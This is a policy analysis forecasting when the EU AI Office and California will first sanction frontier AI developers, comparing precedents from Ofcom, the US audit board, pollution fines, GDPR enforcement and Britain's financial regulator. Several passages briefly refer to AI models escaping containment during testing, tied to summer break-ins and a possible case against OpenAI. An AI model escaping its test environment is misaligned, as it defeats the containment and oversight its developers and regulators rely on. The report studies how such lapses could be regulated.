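Other services changed their practices without being fined. By October 2025, two file-sharing services that Ofcom had contacted, 1Fichier and Gofile, had begun using software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. Four others blocked British users, and Ofcom closed their cases. A suicide forum, the subject of Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, also blocked British users, though it initially told them how to get around the block.

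Age checks spread quickly too. In December 2025 Ofcom reported that more than half of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK had them, and by March 2026 the share was nearly 80%. Ofcom's investigations surely contributed, since it wrote to sites without checks and investigated those that didn't respond. But the duty was new, and many sites may have complied just because the law required it. Ofcom's figures count sites rather than users, so they don't measure how many people moved to the popular sites that still had no checks.

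### Ofcom and the large platforms

Ofcom has treated large platforms more patiently. It thought Snap's risk assessment understated the dangers on the service and believed it had grounds for enforcement, but it gave Snap a last chance to fix the assessment instead of opening an investigation. Ofcom also wrote publicly to the services children use most, and Snap, Meta and Roblox then promised new measures against grooming. It did open an investigation into TikTok.

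In May 2026, X promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. It met the targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom said it was still concerned about how X handled such content.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom later discovered that people whose accounts X hadn't verified as adult could sometimes see pornography. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision. Narrowing the case lets Ofcom concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom was still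 gathering evidence and had not issued provisional findings.

Ofcom fined the small provider in September for a fault the provider had already fixed, though it may not have paid the fine. Ofcom didn't fine X, which had also fixed its fault. The cases differ, because X had age checks that failed only in certain conditions and the small provider had none. Even so, a large company could conclude that Ofcom will let it correct a mistake if it cooperates.

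By October 2026, 19 months after the first duties began, Ofcom had mostly fined companies that wouldn't pay, but that may change. In September it opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026). Meta, X and TikTok have also lost a court challenge to Ofcom's demands for data on how they moderate content. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the court found they had failed to show the demands were disproportionately burdensome. Unlike 4chan, these companies have assets in Britain, and Griffiths expects large firms to be more likely to pay.

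### The audit board's slow start

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in July 2002, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The energy company Enron had collapsed the previous December after years of misleading accounts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents. An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to check too closely. Before the PCAOB, the large audit firms had mostly reviewed each other's work.

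The PCAOB spent its first two years registering firms, hiring inspectors and writing rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, approved the PCAOB's disciplinary procedures in May 2004. The PCAOB issued its first disciplinary orders a year later, on 24 May 2005, after partners at a small New York firm, Goldstein and Morris, hid information from its inspectors. It revoked the firm's registration, which ended the firm's right to audit listed companies, and barred its managing partner. Like Ofcom, the PCAOB started with a small firm that had withheld information from it, but it could put that firm out of the business it regulated without collecting any money.

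The PCAOB first penalized a Big Four firm on 10 December 2007, 43 months after the SEC approved the disciplinary rules. Deloitte paid $1 million over its 2003 audit of Ligand Pharmaceuticals, a drug company that later had to correct its accounts because it had recorded revenue improperly. The PCAOB found that Deloitte had left the partner in charge of the audit even though some of its managers had already concluded that he shouldn't be auditing public companies. Deloitte settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was about 0.01% of the American firm's annual revenue. The next fine for a Big Four firm in the United States, $2 million for Ernst & Young, came in February 2012.

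### Private findings and a year to correct them

The PCAOB relied much more on inspections than on fines. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of audits, often risky ones, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion.

Each inspection report has a public part, which describes faulty audits without naming the clients, and a private part, which describes weaknesses in the firm's quality controls. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the private part stays secret for good if the firm fixes those weaknesses to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months. California's old 30-day notices similarly gave companies that broke its privacy law a chance to fix the problem by a deadline, but fixing quality controls only keeps the private part secret, and the PCAOB can still discipline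 the firm for a bad audit.

The US audit regulator took years to carry out its threat to publish private criticisms of a Big Four firm. It first did so in October 2011, when it released those from a 2007 inspection of Deloitte. The law keeps contested disciplinary cases secret until they are over, so a firm can go on winning clients who don't know about the charges. This gives firms a good reason to fight a case even if they expect to lose.

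### Whether audits improved

Auditing probably improved, though more because of the inspections than the fines. *The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011) examined abnormal accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that neither its cash flow nor a statistical model of its business can explain. Large abnormal accruals can mean that managers are making the results look better than they are and the auditor is allowing it. Among clients of the Big Four, abnormal accruals fell in the year after the first inspections and again after the second. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made many other changes at the same time, such as requiring executives to certify their accounts, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the inspections.

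*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) has a better comparison, because some countries didn't let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those that audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but all these clients had to follow American listing rules, so the other reforms are a less likely explanation.

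Some of the improvement came from bad auditors leaving. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the reforms. They tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor. The PCAOB had not fined most of these firms. Many apparently chose to give up listed clients rather than face an inspection.

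The fine on Deloitte seems to have done less for audit quality. *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs on the Firm or Improve Its Audit Quality?* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2015) compared Deloitte with the other Big Four firms. After the order, Deloitte had more trouble than its rivals keeping clients and raising fees, so the order cost it far more than the $1 million fine. But the study found no difference in audit quality between Deloitte and the others before or after the order. Deloitte may have had little to improve relative to its rivals, or all four firms may have improved together, which this comparison would miss.

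The PCAOB's own inspection results are less encouraging. In 2010 it inspected 309 audits by the eight largest American firms that covered both a company's accounts and its financial controls. In 46 of them, or 15%, the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. The share rose to 22% in 2011. These results show that serious faults were common at the largest firms after seven years of inspections. The increase doesn't prove that audits were getting worse, because inspectors were picking risky audits and may have become stricter.

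### The criticism that it went easy on the largest firms

The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, reported in 2019 that PCAOB inspectors had found serious defects in 808 audits by the Big Four's American firms, but that the PCAOB had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff. The firms had paid a total of $6.5 million in fines, and the group calculated that the PCAOB could have fined them more than $1.6 billion.

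That estimate works out at $2 million per faulty audit, the original legal maximum for a firm that hadn't acted recklessly or repeatedly. No regulator would impose the maximum every time, and not every faulty audit is punishable, but 18 cases is still very few. The PCAOB may have feared that a severe penalty would destroy a firm, since Andersen's collapse had already reduced the five dominant firms to four. A regulator could be similarly reluctant to withdraw a leading AI model.

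The Big Four also had reason to be careful because the SEC could punish them separately. In April 2005 Deloitte agreed to pay the SEC $50 million over its audit of the cable company Adelphia, 50 times the penalty the PCAOB later imposed. The PCAOB could concentrate on inspections partly because another authority was imposing large penalties.

The inspections worried firms enough that some people cheated. Senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and used them to revise completed work before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019, partly for this. The AI Office could create similar pressure if it regularly used its power to test models.

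## Whether an early sanction changes what other firms do

People who want the AI Office and California to act early hope a first sanction will change how the whole industry behaves, which is more than the audit board achieved by fining Deloitte. They also worry that early leniency would lead firms to expect more of it for years. Research on other industries supports the hope more than the worry. Firms do respond when a regulator punishes another firm, though the effect seems to fade within a year or two. A regulator can also lose a reputation for leniency.

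### What a firm learns from one case

Suppose a firm thinks its new regulator is equally likely to be strict or lenient. It expects a strict regulator to punish 60% of the lapses it knows about and a lenient one to punish 10% (both figures are invented). Then the firm learns that the regulator knew about a rival's lapse and did nothing. A strict regulator would leave 40% of such lapses unpunished and a lenient one 90%, so the firm's estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict falls to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. If the regulator had punished the rival, the estimate would have risen to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

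The firm can repeat the calculation after each new case. The last column shows the firm's estimate of *q* in the expected-sanction formula, the chance that it will be sanctioned if it is caught.

| What the firm has seen | Chance that the regulator is strict | Chance of a sanction for its own known lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 35% |
| One lapse unpunished | 31% | 25% |
| One sanction | 86% | 53% |
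| Three lapses unpunished | 8% | 14% |
| Three unpunished, then one sanction | 35% | 27% |
| Three unpunished, then two sanctions | 76% | 48% |

One sanction shifts the firm's belief about the regulator almost twice as far as one unpunished lapse does, because lenient regulators seldom punish anyone, while even strict ones leave many lapses unpunished. In this example, a regulator that leaves the first three lapses unpunished needs two sanctions to recover most of its reputation.

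Four months of silence is much weaker evidence than a lapse the regulator has clearly decided to ignore. Suppose even a strict regulator issues a sanction within four months only 5% of the time, and a lenient one 1%. The probability the firm assigns to the regulator being strict then falls from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. The low odds of a quick sanction are realistic, since even Ofcom took seven months to fine 4chan. Silence becomes stronger evidence as time passes. If a strict regulator always finishes its cases within four years, four years of silence lowers the probability to 31%.

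The AI Office's record up to December should therefore have changed developers' expectations very little. California has had longer to act, but other developers don't know whether the attorney general thinks OpenAI broke its framework, so they can infer less from his silence than the second row of the table suggests.

### Fines that changed the neighbours' behaviour

The clearest evidence that real firms learn this way comes from American paper mills. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 large mills under 23 regulators, mostly state agencies, from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the data include violations that went unpunished. In those nine years, the regulators imposed only 24 fines for water pollution violations, averaging $48,000 each.

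In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the same state. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the figure only to 67%, so the other mills responded almost as strongly as it did. In the second year the reduction was about 27%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Probably little of the drop arose because regulators impose fines after a bad spell, when violations would have fallen anyway. Bad spells at these mills faded within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. It is harder to rule out that a state that began to fine mills had also become tougher in other ways. Violations were also rare to begin with, at a little over 2% of mills in an average month, so most mills had little to improve.

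Whether there was a fine mattered more than its size. By the study's estimates, doubling a fine would have cut violations by only about another 7%. The 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect. This suggests that the AI Office's letters may have little effect either, though a company that ignores one can be fined.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that publicity can improve workplace safety compliance without a large fine. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about some violators. A cutoff rule determined which cases were publicized, so Johnson could compare similar cases on either side of the cutoff. A single press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Companies within about three miles of the violator had 73% fewer violations afterwards, according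 to a summary by the American Economic Association, which published the paper.

Companies improved only where they faced a threat of union action, apparently because they feared how their workers would react. AI developers have few unions, but they compete hard for researchers, who may be able to put similar pressure on them. However, both AI regulators keep a lot confidential, and publicity can't have this effect if nobody hears about the case.

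### Whether companies notice each other's penalties

Other research suggests that firms often do not know about penalties against others in their industry. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan picked eight severe pollution penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency had announced in 2000 and telephoned 233 businesses in the same industries, mostly in the same states. Only 42% of the people responsible for environmental compliance recognised the case from their own industry, even when the interviewer described it.

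Far more of them, 89%, could remember a fine against some other company. And 63% said that hearing about a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Usually they just reviewed their environmental programme, though about a third of the businesses installed new equipment. The researchers estimated that only 10–20% had responded to the particular case they were asked about.

The managers who knew of more penalties mostly didn't think the risk of punishment was higher. They also underestimated the amounts. Of those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed too low, by roughly a factor of ten. So these managers were not making a calculation like the one in the table.

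Thornton and colleagues think that penalties mostly work in two other ways. They remind a company that already means to comply to check that it is doing so, and they reassure it that competitors who cheat will get caught. The study cites Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls in the Second World War. He thought 20% of people would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the 5% got caught.

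The survey results conflict with the paper mill results less than they appear to. The mills were all major plants, while about 70% of the workplaces in the survey had fewer than 100 employees. Larger companies in the survey were also more likely to have acted. The survey took place more than 25 years after serious enforcement of American environmental law began, and by then most companies took it for granted that the state would punish serious pollution. The researchers wrote that they had "little to say" about the early stages of a regulatory programme, when a penalty may have more effect on other firms.

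The same team also interviewed managers at chemical and electroplating plants and concluded in *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than individual penalties. If that is right, the first decision under a new law matters mostly as the start of sustained enforcement.

### What data protection fines did

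On 31 December 2021 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their cookie banners made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct how 11,364 European websites had asked for consent since 2018. One of the researchers works at the CNIL. In France, 16% more websites had a reject button by March 2022, and another 22% by September.

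The study found no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendations on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period for following them ended in March 2021. French websites apparently waited until a company was fined. The CNIL had first fined Google almost three years before that, so a sanction doesn't have to be a regulator's first to change what other firms do. It may matter more that the sanction contains a simple instruction they can copy.

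However, only 81 of the French websites had a detectable banner throughout the period, so each one that changed shifts the result by more than a percentage point. Some may have copied Google, which announced a new banner in April 2022, without considering fines. Across countries, compliance was higher where regulators had brought more cases, but it was more strongly associated with whether they had published guidance. In Slovakia, where the researchers found no cases or guidance, 43% of the websites with banners had a reject button by 2024, slightly more than in France.

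Private complaints also had an effect. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb targeted 500 websites that used the same consent software, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems. The Midas Project has had less success with OpenAI, but adding a button is easy, and so is verifying that it is there.

A study of German privacy policies by Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) examined how companies respond to a vaguer duty. The GDPR requires them to disclose certain facts, which is easy to check, and to use language that people can understand. After it took effect, companies disclosed more, but on the whole their policies did not become more readable. Companies under a data protection authority with a larger budget did more about readability, while the budget made little difference to disclosure. This suggests that developers will publish the training-data summaries required by the AI Act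 whoever enforces it. Their opinion of the AI Office would matter more for duties such as assessing systemic risk, where they can do a poor job and still claim to have complied.

### How a lenient regulator became feared

Britain's former financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority, is a good example of a regulator that repaired its reputation. It won no convictions for insider dealing (trading on confidential information) from 2004 to 2008. It won its first in March 2009, and by the end of 2013 it and its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, had won 23.

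Traders seem to have responded to enforcement. The regulator tracks how often a company's share price rises abnormally in the two days before a takeover announcement, which can be a sign that insiders are buying. Goldman, Hunt, Minter and colleagues (2014), in *Why has the FCA's market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased since 2009?*, report that this happened before about 30% of takeovers until 2009 and about 15% by 2013. Because of how the regulator defines "abnormal", the figure would be around 10% even without insider trading, so most of the excess had gone. The drop began in the last quarter of 2009, some months after the first conviction.

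The researchers worked for the FCA, but they tested several explanations that would give its enforcement less credit. Neither their choice of method nor the types of company involved could account for the fall. They couldn't rule out that the financial crisis had driven habitual insider traders out of the industry, or that those who remained had learned to hide their trades. They also cite earlier research that found less insider trading after a country's first prosecution, but not after it passed a law against the practice, which supports the idea that a first case has a distinct effect.

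The FSA changed several things at once. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "People should be very frightened of the FSA". He was also hiring 280 more specialist and supervisory staff, a 30% increase in supervisory capacity, according to Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009). In *Enforcement and Credible Deterrence in the FCA*, McDermott (2013), the FCA's head of enforcement, attributed the success to a clear mandate, enough resources and years of patient work. Defendants in the first few cases raised procedural challenges as far as the Supreme Court, and what the regulator learned there helped it bring harder cases.

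The FSA's first convictions were of two relatives by marriage who had made about £50,000 from one deal. Within four years it was convicting City professionals with profits in the millions, and more defendants were pleading guilty. So the FSA needed to win and then keep bringing cases, but it didn't need to start with a famous target. Stott reports in *Market abuse enforcement* that by 2013 Sants thought the regulator had achieved his aim, at least for market abuse.

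The improvement was uneven. The measure was back at 22% in 2017 before falling to about 10% in 2018, according to City AM's *Annual fall in suspect share dealing occurring before takeovers, FCA report finds*. The number of open market-abuse investigations then fell by 35% over a few years, and the regulator announced no outcomes in 2021/22 (Allen & Overy's *FCA and PRA enforcement trends*). The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* reports 41.1% for 2025, against a five-year average of 33.7%. A new method produces higher numbers, so these figures aren't comparable with the 15% of 2013, but they provide no evidence that the fear of 2009 became permanent.

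### From paper mills to AI developers

The paper mill results are relevant even though there are few leading AI developers, because each regulator in that study had only about nine mills on average, so the mills' managers were also learning from a handful of neighbours. More than half of the managers in the telephone survey missed the news of enforcement, but AI developers' lawyers will read the first decision the day it comes out. *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005), another study of paper mills, found that plants belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

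The bigger problem is that AI developers differ from one another more than mills do. Mills that exceeded their monthly limits had all done much the same thing, so neighbouring mills knew what to avoid. A developer can argue that OpenAI's case was special, and OpenAI says that California singled it out.

In the earlier example, with two kinds of regulator, a sanction against OpenAI raised a rival's estimate of the chance of a sanction for its own known lapse from 35% to 53%. If there is also a third kind, which treats OpenAI strictly and everyone else leniently, and the rival thinks all three equally likely, the estimate rises only from 27% to 33%. A second sanction would raise other developers' estimates of their own risk far more if it were against a different developer than if it were against OpenAI again.

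AI developers also have more to gain from a violation than mills did. A mill could often avoid a violation with better maintenance and more attention, so a fine of $48,000 was worth worrying about. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in turnover takes in about $55 million a day. If a proper safety evaluation would delay an important release by two weeks, the developer might skip it even after its estimate of *q* had doubled, particularly under SB 53.

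An early sanction may influence other firms more by reassuring them than by frightening them. A developer that holds a model back for testing can lose customers to one that doesn't, and it will accept that loss more readily if it expects the regulator to punish the rival. Many developers probably belong to Bowles's 75%, who are willing to be careful as long as they don't look foolish for it. No study has measured this effect among AI companies, and none can until regulators have imposed some sanctions.

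If the effect of a fine on other firms wears off as fast as it did among the mills, a regulator would need a new case every year or two to maintain it. The AI Office and California supervise so few developers that they may not find enough breaches they can prove. The AI Office could also keep developers' attention by routinely testing models between cases, but California's attorney general can do so only by suing.

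## What the record predicts for the first AI decisions

By 6 December 2026, neither the AI Office nor California had issued a formal decision against an AI developer. Judging by earlier regulators, the AI Office will more likely than not take until 2029 to find a developer in breach. In California, a penalty under the state's older laws will probably come before one under SB 53.

### The precedents side by side

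This table counts months from the day each regulator could first impose sanctions. It includes settlements with a public penalty, because California's attorney general has settled nearly all his privacy cases. A breach is "procedural" if the firm failed to give required information to the regulator, and "substantive" if it did something the law exists to prevent.

| Regulator | Powers began | First decision | First against a large firm | Share of maximum fine | Kind of breach |
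|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit board | May 2004 | Goldstein and Morris, May 2005 (12 months) | Deloitte, December 2007 (43 months) | 50% | Procedural, then substantive |
| France, GDPR | May 2018 | Google, January 2019 (8 months) | Same | about 1% | Substantive |
| Ireland, GDPR | May 2018 | Tusla, April 2020 (22 months) | Twitter, December 2020 (30 months) | about 1% | Substantive, then procedural |
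| California attorney general, CCPA | July 2020 | Sephora, August 2022 (26 months) | Same | no overall maximum | Substantive |
| European Commission, DSA | August 2023 | X, December 2025 (27 months) | Same | unknown | Mixed |
| European Commission, DMA | March 2024 | Apple and Meta, April 2025 (14 months) | Same | 1.5% and 1.4% | Substantive |
| Ofcom | March 2025 | 4chan, October 2025 (7 months) | None by October 2026 (19 months) | 0.1% | Procedural |

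The share of the maximum is for each regulator's first fine on a large firm, except Ofcom's, which is for its fine on 4chan. The two GDPR shares are rough estimates based on the companies' revenue at the time. Twitter's breach fell under a lower ceiling of 2% of turnover. Deloitte's share is high only because the ceiling was $2 million per faulty audit.

Ofcom and the audit board each reached a first decision quickly by choosing a small firm that had withheld information. They were slower with large firms. The audit board took another two and a half years to penalise Deloitte, and Ofcom had still not fined a major platform. The time to a first decision against a large firm is therefore the more useful figure for the AI Office. The median for the seven regulators is 26 or 27 months, depending on when Ofcom reaches such a decision.

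### The dates these precedents imply

The dates below show roughly when the AI Office would issue its first decision if it worked at the pace of each of these regulators, counting from 2 August 2026. The last row counts from 1 January 2026, when California could first seek penalties under SB 53.

| Pace | Projected first decision |
|---|---|
| Ofcom (4chan) | end of February 2027 |
| France (Google) | end of March 2027 |
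| DMA (Apple and Meta) | September 2027 |
| DSA (X) | November 2028 |
| Ireland (Twitter) | February 2029 |
| US audit board (Deloitte) | early 2030 |
| California privacy law (Sephora), for SB 53 | end of February 2028 |

The AI Office has already gone longer without opening proceedings than the Commission did in its faster earlier cases. The Commission opened its first DMA investigations 18 days after the main duties began, and it opened the case against X in less than four months. The AI Office passed four months in early December without opening proceedings against anyone.

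A safer estimate counts from the opening of proceedings. Stanciuc relays Bloomberg's report that the Commission may open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission's proceedings against Apple and Meta took 13 months, those against X took 24, and those against AliExpress and Google took 28. If the AI cases open in January 2027, the same durations would put decisions in February 2028, January 2029 and May 2029. The September 2027 date is therefore probably too early, unless the AI Office brings a much simpler case against another company.

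### Which precedents fit best

The DSA is the closest precedent for the AI Office's enforcement of the AI Act, because the Commission enforces both laws and both require risk assessments. A case about whether OpenAI assessed the danger of a model escaping would resemble the unresolved part of the X case, so it could well take longer than the 27 months the Commission took to fine X.

The DMA is a weaker guide because it gives companies specific instructions. For example, it required Apple to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers, and Apple either did or didn't. The AI Act has only a few duties of that kind, such as publishing a summary of training data, and the AI Office could enforce those at roughly the DMA's pace.

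Ofcom's seven months would be realistic only if a developer ignored the AI Office, as 4chan ignored Ofcom. OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to their requests, but the August letters went to more than 30 companies, and the Commission hasn't said whether all of them answered. A company with no European office could ignore the AI Office.

Ireland's record is useful mainly for testing whether central enforcement is faster. In Ireland's three disputed cases, consulting other countries' authorities and settling their objections took seven to ten months. Without those months, Ireland would still have needed almost two years to fine Twitter. The Commission didn't have to consult other authorities in this way about X, and it took 27 months.

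California's privacy law is the obvious comparison for SB 53. SB 53 should be quicker to enforce in some respects, since it has no 30-day cure period and covers only a handful of large developers. But the attorney general's office sent its first privacy notices on the day its powers began, while it has announced no step under SB 53 in 11 months. It could also test retailers' websites with a browser setting, and it can't test a vague safety framework that way.

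SB 53 also gives the office fewer grounds to act. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over any violation of its provisions, whereas SB 53 allows penalties only for listed failures. Late in the process, the Legislature narrowed that list by limiting some categories of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California State Assembly analysis. On balance, the first SB 53 decision seems likely to take longer than the 26 months in the Sephora case.

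### What could speed up or slow down the AI Office

The AI Office has some advantages over its predecessors. It supervises far fewer companies than a data protection authority, and it didn't have to discover the summer's break-ins, because the companies disclosed them and outside researchers published a detailed account of the largest. Quietly dropping the matter would also be embarrassing, because Virkkunen has talked about the requests in interviews and speeches, and members of the European Parliament have publicly pressed for evaluations and fines.

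But the office has a small staff and a growing workload. Besides the duties on general-purpose models, it now enforces the AI Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices for some AI systems, according to the European Commission. These are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms. Christoph expects the extra responsibilities to worsen the staff shortage, and notes that the Commission's DSA team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases. This is a good reason to expect the AI Office to be slower than the DSA team was with X.

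The law is untested too. Nobody knows whether the EU's courts will accept that the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing, and the Commission will want a decision that survives an appeal. Results like TikTok's partial win in Dublin make officials more careful.

Cooperation also slows enforcement. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission could have set a deadline if it had had the power to demand access. When a company keeps talking and eventually hands over what the office wants, the office also can't fine it for refusing, which would be the easiest ground for a quick fine.

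The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. In July it fined Google €890 million, the largest total against one company under the DMA (South China Morning Post, *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury*, 2026). President Trump responded by threatening tariffs and a trade investigation (Digital Journal, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026). The US trade representative said the fine put the EU-US trade deal in doubt (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

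The Commission expected American pressure and fined Google anyway. Such pressure therefore seems more likely to delay a decision against OpenAI or Anthropic by some months, or to reduce the fine, than to prevent the decision. It could matter more in a marginal case, such as one where an official already doubts that the Act covers testing and so has another reason to settle.

### The forecast

The estimates below are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with most of them by ten points or more. A "finding" is a Commission decision that a provider of a general-purpose model broke the AI Act, with or without a fine. The California rows cover any penalty that a court imposes on a frontier developer for a safety lapse or approves as part of a settlement.

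| Event | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission makes a developer's commitments binding | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| The Commission makes a finding against a developer | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| California wins a penalty under older laws alone | 20% | 40% | 55% |
| California wins a penalty under SB 53 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 40% estimate for a Commission finding by the end of 2028 starts from the Commission's record. By late July 2026 it had opened proceedings over 11 services under the DSA and against Apple, Meta and Google under the DMA. Three of those 14 cases (Apple, Meta and Temu), or 21%, ended in a fine within 23 months, which is as long as the period from January 2027 to the end of 2028. At that rate, the chance of at least one fine from two investigations would be 1 − 0.79², or about 38%.

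Some of the 14 began less than 23 months ago, so the true rate is higher. But the formula treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as independent, when they would probably succeed or fail together because both would involve the same question about testing. A separate case over a missing document would raise the estimate slightly. These corrections roughly cancel out.

**The Commission's first finding will probably be of a procedural breach.** There is about a 60% chance that it will concern missing, late or misleading information, including a required document that the developer didn't publish. The Commission could fine a developer for any of these breaches without settling what the Act means by systemic risk.

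In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under its merger rules for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp takeover, five months after sending the company its objections. A similar case against an AI developer is the most plausible way for the Commission to reach a finding in 2027.

The first decisions could also concern missing documents. In January 2026 Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had described their training data only in broad terms, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had already published detailed templates. The Commission said at the time that it was willing to impose fines. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, which an official can check in a few minutes. According to Mätzler, the August requests were written on the assumption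 that developers had done this, among other preparations.

The main argument against this forecast is that the investigations Bloomberg describes are about safety. Also, neither of the Commission's first decisions under the DSA and DMA punished a company for withholding information from it. But a safety case against OpenAI or Anthropic will probably take longer than a missing-document case against a less prominent developer, and is more likely to end without a finding.

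**The first fine will probably be far below the maximum.** There is about an 80% chance that it will be less than a tenth of the legal ceiling. Of the six Commission fines in the earlier table whose share of the ceiling is known, all were below 10% and four were below 2%. A very small developer could be an exception, because its ceiling is €15 million however little it earns, and even a modest fine might exceed a tenth of that.

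**There is a roughly even chance that the Commission will accept binding commitments before it makes any finding.** DSA enforcement began this way when TikTok promised in August 2024 to withdraw its rewards app from the EU, 16 months before the fine on X. OpenAI or Anthropic could promise to isolate its tests better and let outsiders check. The company would avoid a finding that it broke the law, and the Commission would not have to ask a court whether the law covers testing.

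Commitments would show other developers what the Commission considers adequate containment, but not whether the law requires it. Christoph thinks early commitments could be a powerful tool if the Commission makes them public and binding, but that developers would take vague assurances as a sign that it wants to avoid a fight. The Act provides for these commitments only where they address a systemic risk, so a company that failed to publish a summary of its training data would need another way to resolve its case.

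**California will probably rely on its older laws.** There is about an 80% chance that the state's first penalty against a frontier developer for a safety lapse will rest on the Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance or another general law, without a finding under SB 53. The state has already filed such a case against OpenAI, which might settle before it goes public. A settlement could also resolve an SB 53 claim, which would be the quickest way for the state to get its first penalty under the new law.

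### What others have predicted

Lawyers have mostly avoided naming a date. In *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the AI Office's approach is hard to predict, but warns that an inaccurate answer to a request may itself lead to enforcement. That warning fits the forecast of a procedural breach. Christoph observed in May that none of the early DSA proceedings led to a fine in the first year. He took that as evidence that a regulator can be credible before it fines anyone, because platforms saw the Commission ask questions and publish preliminary findings.

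Forecasting platforms have asked easier questions than whether regulators will impose fines. Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a market with few traders, put the chance of formal action against a leading developer during 2026 at 63% in May. It counted a publicly announced request for information as enforcement. Virkkunen's remarks in October appear to meet that test, so the traders who bet on action were probably right, but the result is almost no help in predicting fines.

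In November 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35% chance that the Commission would designate a model as carrying systemic risk by the end of that year (Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025)). When the Commission designates a model, it only tells the provider that the heavier duties apply and doesn't impose a sanction.

The closest thing to a published forecast about SB 53 is a Manifold market, *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?*, which gave a 50% chance that Congress would override the law's main provisions by then. The market had so little trading that its price is very weak evidence, but the question matters because pre-emption would sharply reduce the chance of any penalty under SB 53.

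None of these forecasts gives a probability for a first fine, so they neither support nor contradict the table above. Bloomberg's report is still the best outside evidence because its sources apparently know the Commission's plans, but it covers only the first step.

### The objection that the model will be gone

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in the summer and GPT-6 Astra in September. If the Commission decided a case about the July break-in in November 2028, the models involved would be more than two years old. OpenAI would probably have long since stopped selling them, and few people would still care what they could do. On this view, regulators that take two years to decide a case can't regulate an industry that replaces its products every few months.

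The objection is strongest when a model is already dangerous. A fine in 2028 would not protect people whom the model could harm in 2026, and an order to withdraw it would be pointless by then. To act in time, the Commission would have to use interim measures, which it has not yet done under the AI Act.

But a regulator usually punishes a company for what it did, and a company's practices carry over from one model to the next. Developers reuse their test environments, monitoring systems and rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Midas Project's September complaint, for example, alleged the same omission in three consecutive releases.

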